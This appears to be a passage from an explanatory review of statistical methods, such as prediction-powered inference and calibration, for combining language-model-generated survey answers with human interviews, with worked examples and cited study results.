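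Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for much exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing. For example, a researcher might simulate responses to 50 versions of a message and test the best five on people. If the model ranks the versions badly, the researcher loses time or misses a good message, but the final result still comes from human responses. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, and readers expect a known risk of error. Hullman and colleagues argue that only calibration can provide this when some of the answers are generated.

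Even for exploration, they expect a model's ranking of ideas to be coarser than it looks. Simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues got the direction of the effect right in 10 of 12 cases, and the two failures were among the smaller effects. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, warn that researchers often cite evidence from exploratory uses to support forecasts of how a population will react to a policy or product, although such forecasts require much more of the model.

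### Why small errors can ruin an estimate

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out the conditions under which economists can use a model's output in their analysis. Predicting outcomes requires only that there is no leakage. Estimating a relationship, such as the effect of party on donations, also requires that the model's errors leave the relationship unchanged.

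Small errors can still bias an analysis, because errors that cancel in an average can distort the difference between groups. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues describe, a model labeled 90% of cases correctly. A regression on its labels was still off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

In tests on financial and political texts, Ludwig and colleagues found that changing the model or the wording of the prompt could alter the size, sign and statistical significance of a regression coefficient. A researcher without human data cannot detect the model's errors. Ludwig and colleagues recommend collecting a small validation sample of human measurements to correct them. They apply the same reasoning to simulated people, who can "amplify – but not fully replace" a small sample of real ones.

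### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method of this kind in 2023, called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a country's adults support a policy. The researcher interviews 200 randomly chosen adults and has profiles of another 10,000 from a census. A model predicts an answer for all 10,200 people from their profiles, as a probability between 0 and 1. The estimate is

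estimate = average generated answer of the 10,000 + average of (human answer − generated answer) among the 200.

Suppose the generated answers average 61% support for the 10,000 people in the census. Among the 200 people interviewed, 52% support the policy, but the generated answers for those same people average 60%. The model overestimates support by 8 points among them, so the corrected estimate is 61 − 8 = 53%.

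The bias cancels because it appears in both terms with opposite signs. If the generated answers would average G across the whole population and the human answers would average H, then on average the first term equals G and the second equals H − G, so their sum is H however wrong the model is. For example, if the model predicted that everyone would express support, the estimate would be 100 + (52 − 100) = 52%, the same as the interview result.

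The correction is not free of random error. With N generated answers and n human ones from separate samples, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (variance of the generated answers ÷ N) + (variance of the errors ÷ n).

Suppose the variance is 0.25 for the human answers, 0.20 for the generated answers and 0.16 for the errors. The 200 interviews alone would give a variance of 0.25 ÷ 200 = 0.00125, which is a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Adding the generated answers lowers the variance to 0.20 ÷ 10,000 + 0.16 ÷ 200 = 0.00082 and the standard error to 2.9 points. A survey without generated answers would need 0.25 ÷ 0.00082 ≈ 305 people to be as precise.

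Nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the 200 people, so generating answers for a million profiles instead of 10,000 would raise the equivalent sample size only from 305 to about 312.

### The limit on the gain

The same estimate can be written as the human average plus an adjustment:

estimate = 52% + λ × (61% − 60%).

The model's predicted support happens to be slightly lower for the 200 interviewees than for the census profiles, so the formula raises the estimate a little. The weight λ sets how much of this difference to use. A weight of 1 gives the calculation above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's predictions. The estimate has no bias for any fixed λ, so researchers can choose the value that makes it most precise.

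When N is very large, the variance is (variance of *human answer − λ × generated answer*) ÷ n. It is smallest when λ equals the covariance between human and generated answers divided by the variance of the generated ones. At that value, the variance is

(variance of the human answers ÷ n) × (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between people's real answers and the answers the model generates for them. The n interviews are therefore worth n ÷ (1 − r²). The table shows what 200 interviews are worth with the best weight and with a weight of 1, if N is very large and generated answers vary as much as human ones.

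| Correlation r | Best weight | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 people | 125 people |
| 0.35 | 228 people | 154 people |
| 0.5 | 267 people | 200 people |
| 0.65 | 346 people | 286 people |
| 0.8 | 556 people | 500 people |

The example of 305 people had a correlation of about 0.65, which is optimistic for simulated respondents. Digital twins in the 19 new studies had an average correlation of only 0.2 with the people they were based on. At that correlation, 200 interviews would be worth about 208. Verasight's panel costs roughly $4.50 per interview, so the generated answers would save about $36.

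When the correlation is below 0.5, a weight of 1 adds more noise than it removes. At a correlation of 0.2, it loses the equivalent of 75 of the 200 interviews. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, report that a weight of 1 reduced precision in a comparison by Krsteski and colleagues on two human surveys. A tuned weight raised the effective sample size by about 14% for one question about diet.

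Researchers don't need a huge number of profiles to get most of the gain. In an example by Hou and Wang, 100 interviews and 900 additional profiles are worth about as much as 148 interviews when the correlation is 0.6. With unlimited profiles, they would be worth 156. Asking the model about the same 900 people again adds no profiles, but averaging several answers per profile can still help because it reduces random noise in the predictions and so raises the correlation.

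### Mixed-subjects designs

Broska, Howes and van Loon use PPI to plan experiments that combine human and generated answers, which they call a mixed-subjects design. Before collecting any data, the researcher uses the model's expected accuracy and the cost of each human and generated answer to choose how many of each to buy. The same calculation gives the effective sample size, the number of people who would give an equally precise result without any generated answers.

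Their test on moral dilemmas combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 generated ones. The effective sample size rose to at most 11,275, so the generated decisions added no more precision than 1,275 extra human ones would have. If the formula for an average also held for these causal effects, this would imply a correlation of about 0.35 between the human and generated decisions.

Better models may raise the gains, but people's inconsistency limits them. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.6 because some of their answers vary at random, no model can predict the random part, and r² cannot exceed 0.6. Two hundred interviews could then be worth at most 200 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 500 interviews.

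Hullman and colleagues, who include Broska, also object that a researcher needs enough human answers to measure the model's error reliably, and by then those answers may be enough on their own. They consider the method most useful where precision matters and participants are expensive, as in trials of health interventions. The usual confidence intervals are also accurate only when n is reasonably large.

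#### Choosing which questions to ask people

A researcher with many questions and few interviews can also gain by dividing the interviews unevenly among the questions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, collect more human answers for questions whose generated answers are harder to correct.

The questions that need the most human answers are those on which the model's errors vary most, which are not necessarily those on which it is furthest off. If a model is 20 points too high for everybody, a few interviews are enough to measure and correct the error. If it is right on average but often wrong about individuals, the errors vary widely and the correction needs many interviews. The best way to divide the human answers among questions is in proportion to the standard deviation of the model's errors. For example,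 if the standard deviations on two questions are 0.3 and 0.5 and the researcher can collect 200 answers, the best division is 75 for the first and 125 for the second.

The researcher has to predict these standard deviations before the interviews, and Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted them from features of the questions. On the Twin-2K-500 dataset, their method lowered the mean squared error by 11.4% compared with ordinary human averages from evenly divided interviews. On the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, where the generated answers came from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reduction was 10.5%. Most of the gain came from reallocating the human answers, and little from adding the generated ones.

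Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune the model instead of correcting its output. According to Hou and Wang, the comparison by Krsteski and colleagues supports reserving the answers for correction, at least with the small budgets they studied.

### What the correction assumes

Calibration has no requirement that the model be accurate, but it depends heavily on the human sample.

**The interviewees must represent the target population.** Suppose a survey invites equal numbers of young and old people, but 50 young and 150 old people respond. The model's answers are 10 points too high for the young and 2 points too high for the old. The average error among the respondents is (50 × 10 + 150 × 2) ÷ 200 = 4 points, but the average among everyone invited is 6, so the corrected estimate will be 2 points too high.

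Weighting the respondents to match the population's ages, as with personas, brings the average error to the correct 6 points. But weights cannot help if the decision to respond depends on the answer, for example if people who dislike the policy refuse the interview at every age. Hou and Wang suggest limiting how large the remaining error can be. If the researcher can argue that the model's error among respondents in each group is within 3 points of its error in the whole group, the corrected average is off by at most 3 points from this cause.

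**The model must not have learned from the human sample.** If the 200 interviews come from a public survey and the model has memorized the answers, its error on them would be zero and the correction would change nothing, even though its answers for the other 10,000 people might still be 8 points too high. This requirement is weaker than the one for relying on the model alone, because the model can have read about the topic as long as it treats the interviewed people no differently from everyone else.

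Tuning the prompt on the same 200 interviewees causes the same problem. To avoid it, the researcher can use cross-fitting, which means tuning on some of the interviews, measuring the error on the rest, and then repeating with the two parts swapped.

Each subgroup needs its own human answers, because a correction for the whole country can make a group's figure worse. Suppose 50% of men and 50% of women support a policy, and the model estimates 66% for men and 50% for women. Its average is 58%, so the national correction is −8 points. Applying that correction to everyone changes the estimate to 58% for men and 42% for women, although the original estimate for women was correct.

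In a real case from Krsteski and colleagues, described by Tigre and Souto, a correction for the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7% but increased the bias for women by 58.5%. A researcher can avoid this by estimating a separate correction for each group, but 200 interviews split equally among eight groups leave 25 people in each. The standard error of each group's human average is then 10 points, and even a correlation of 0.65 reduces it only to about 7.6.

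**The human answers must measure the outcome of interest.** PPI moves the generated average toward what the interviewees say, but Kutzner and colleagues point out that clients often commission simulations to predict what people will do. If 40% of interviewees say they would buy a product and 15% later buy it, a perfect correction still gives 40%. Kutzner and colleagues recommend testing simulated respondents against recorded behavior, such as purchases or enrollments, and say such tests so far exist only for laboratory tasks and economic games. Some of these researchers work for Artificial Societies, a company with an interest in simulated populations, so they are partly criticizing their own field.

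### How many respondents a model is worth

The gain from PPI depends on how well a model predicts individuals. A model can also be useful on its own if it predicts the overall shares well, and researchers have begun to express this accuracy as an equivalent number of human respondents.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, find this number by asking how many generated answers a researcher can safely use. Suppose the true share is 40% and the model's is 60%. With a handful of generated answers, the confidence interval is so wide that it still includes 40%. In one illustration, it excludes the true share once there are about 18 or more answers. The method works as follows:

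1. Collect a set of similar questions that people have already answered.
2. For each question, compute a confidence interval from the first k generated answers, slightly widened.
3. Count how often the interval misses the human average.
4. Choose the largest k for which the misses stay below a limit, at that k and at every smaller one.

For 95% confidence, the limit is 2.5% of questions instead of 5%, because the human averages contain random error too. When an interval misses the true value, it also misses the human average only about half the time, so the count includes about half of the misses.

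The chosen k also measures how many people the model can stand in for. Huang and colleagues compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. If a model contained k hidden people and answered by picking one at random, the method would recover k.

This guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to each one. Hou and Wang give an example in which intervals contain the truth 99% of the time for nine tenths of the tasks and 59% of the time for the rest. The average is 95%, but a researcher whose question is in the last tenth gets a much less reliable interval without any warning.

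#### Results for current models

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use a simpler definition:

worth = variance of one person's answer ÷ the model's average squared error.

If opinion is evenly split on a yes/no question, the variance of one answer is 0.25. A model that is typically 10 percentage points off has a squared error of 0.01, so its estimate is as accurate as a random sample of 25 people. On older surveys, the method of Huang and colleagues gives an equivalent sample about half as large as this calculation does, mainly because it has to allow for the questions where a model does worst.

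The team asked 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, to estimate the share of a population that would choose each answer. On 961 questions from seven long-running survey programs, the models' estimates were as informative as a sample of between 6 and 23 people. On 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49 people. These newer questions came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

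For comparison, guessing an equal share for every option was worth 4 people, and using another country's real answers to the same question was worth 10. Leakage probably inflated some results on older surveys. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on the General Social Survey but between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programs.

The best model was worth 23 people overall, but its accuracy varied widely between questions. It did better than 23 people on three quarters of the questions, but the worst tenth produced half of its squared error. A second model is little help in finding those questions, because when the best model was more than 5 points off, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. All 16 models combined were worth 25 people, although they would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated.

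#### Combining the model's estimate with interviews

Bang and colleagues add a model's estimate to a survey as if it came from extra respondents. Suppose 52% of 100 interviewees support a policy, and a model that is as accurate as a survey of 23 people estimates 60%. The combined figure is (100 × 52 + 23 × 60) ÷ 123 = 53.5%. Averaged over many questions, this is as accurate as interviewing 123 people.

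The weight on the generated data has to reflect both the model's bias and its random error. In an example by Hou and Wang, 100 interviews have a standard error of 5 points, while a large generated sample has a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 10 points. Weighting by the standard errors alone would give the generated data 96% of the weight. Including the bias reduces this to 20%. The researcher usually doesn't know the bias on a new question, so the weight has to be estimated from similar past questions. The method tolerates some error in this estimate. Giving the model three times its proper weight relative to the interviews raises the average squared error by at most 12.5% compared with using the interviews alone.

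Combining estimates adds the equivalent of a fixed number of interviews, while the gain from PPI grows with the sample. If the model is worth 23 interviews and its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with individual answers, combining estimates makes 20 interviews equivalent to 43, and PPI makes them equivalent to about 21. With 2,000 interviews, the results are 2,023 and about 2,083. The two methods gain the same amount at around 550 interviews. But the combined estimate is biased toward the model on every question, so an ordinary confidence interval around it is not valid. PPI is the better choice for a researcher who has to defend one particular number, even when the sample is small and the gain is tiny.

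#### Putting real results in the prompt

Human answers to one question can also improve a model's estimates on other questions. Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from weekly US polls. The table gives the value of Claude Fable 5.2's estimates as an equivalent number of human respondents. For groups, such as young voters, the number refers to respondents in that group.

| What the estimate used | Whole population | Groups |
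|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 31 | 27 |
| The model and 12 others, combined | 33 | – |
| The real overall result, without a model | – | 15 |
| The model, with real results of 3 other questions | 39 | – |
| The model, with real results of half the survey | 51 | – |
| The model, with the real overall result for that question | – | 163 |

The large gain for groups comes mostly from canceling errors, as in PPI. Suppose the model estimates 55% support in the country and 65% among people under 35, and the real national figure is 48%. If the model is about 7 points too high for both, the 10-point gap between them is still about right, and a better estimate for the young is 48 + 10 = 58%. With this subtraction alone, the model's group estimates were worth 116 human respondents, up from 27. Unlike a separate correction for each group, it fails when the model's error for a group differs much from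 its national error.

The source of the real answers mattered more than their date. Adding results from other pollsters in the same week raised the worth of Claude Fable 5.2 only from 30 people to 31, while adding results from the same survey raised it to 54. Answers to the same question from an earlier week, typically 12 days old, were worth 286 people by themselves.

These gains don't justify skipping questions. With an average of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and adding the model was equivalent to interviewing 81 people. Asking 100 people half of the questions and having the model estimate the other half was equivalent to interviewing 72. Bang and colleagues repeated the main tests on two later poll reports without changing their procedure and got similar results. But most of the recent polls concerned politics around one US election, and the tests covered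 only the share of people choosing each answer, not how each person's answers relate to one another.

### Trust, correct or walk away

Tigre and Souto turn the conditions for using simulated consumers into three possible decisions, and the researcher chooses one for each customer segment and question.

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Trust the generated answers | Human answers to the target question, kept out of the panel's construction, that agree with the generated ones |
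| Correct them | Human answers to the target question, a list of everyone invited, a record of who responded, some chance of a response from every kind of person, and good reason to think that people with the same profile respond regardless of their answers |
| Walk away | Applies when the evidence for the other two is missing or unfavorable |

Before collecting new answers, a researcher can check whether the personas cover the right customers, whether generated answers match human ones for people with the same profile, and whether different models agree. Failing one of these checks can be a reason not to use the panel, but passing all of them doesn't show that the panel is reliable. Bang and colleagues found that the strongest models mostly make the same mistakes, so models can agree on wrong answers.

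The correction resembles PPI with weights for nonresponse. It takes the model's average prediction for everyone invited and adds the average error among respondents, with extra weight for the kinds of people who rarely respond. It uses a prediction of people's answers and an estimate of how likely each person is to respond, and it removes the bias if either is right. Tigre and Souto confirmed this in simulations with a known true answer, where the bias was below 0.03. But the 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 88 to 94% of the time when the estimated chances of responding were wrong.

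When people's decision to respond depended on their answers, the bias was about 0.23 and the intervals almost never contained the truth. Tigre and Souto found the same contrast when they hid some of the real human answers in ANES and Twin-2K-500. A researcher cannot tell from the respondents' answers alone whether responding depended on those answers, so the rules require a reason to believe that the two are unrelated. Many online panels would fail at an earlier step because they keep no list of everyone they invited.

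The rules do not identify which part of a simulation caused the error. Sen and colleagues (2026) address this with a framework called total simulated survey error. It adapts the standard list of errors in human surveys, which separates errors about who is in the sample, such as missing groups and nonresponse, from errors in measuring what people think, such as badly worded questions. As Suchecki and Florès describe it, the framework assigns errors to stages of the simulation's design. In a test on votes in the 2024 US election, adding attitudes, such as party and ideology, to the persona improved accuracy more consistently than any other choice.

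This improvement is hard to use in a correction. PPI requires the same information about people who were not interviewed as about those who were, and a census records age and education but not ideology. The researcher therefore has to take the 10,000 profiles from a large survey that asked about politics, or use weaker predictions based on census data.
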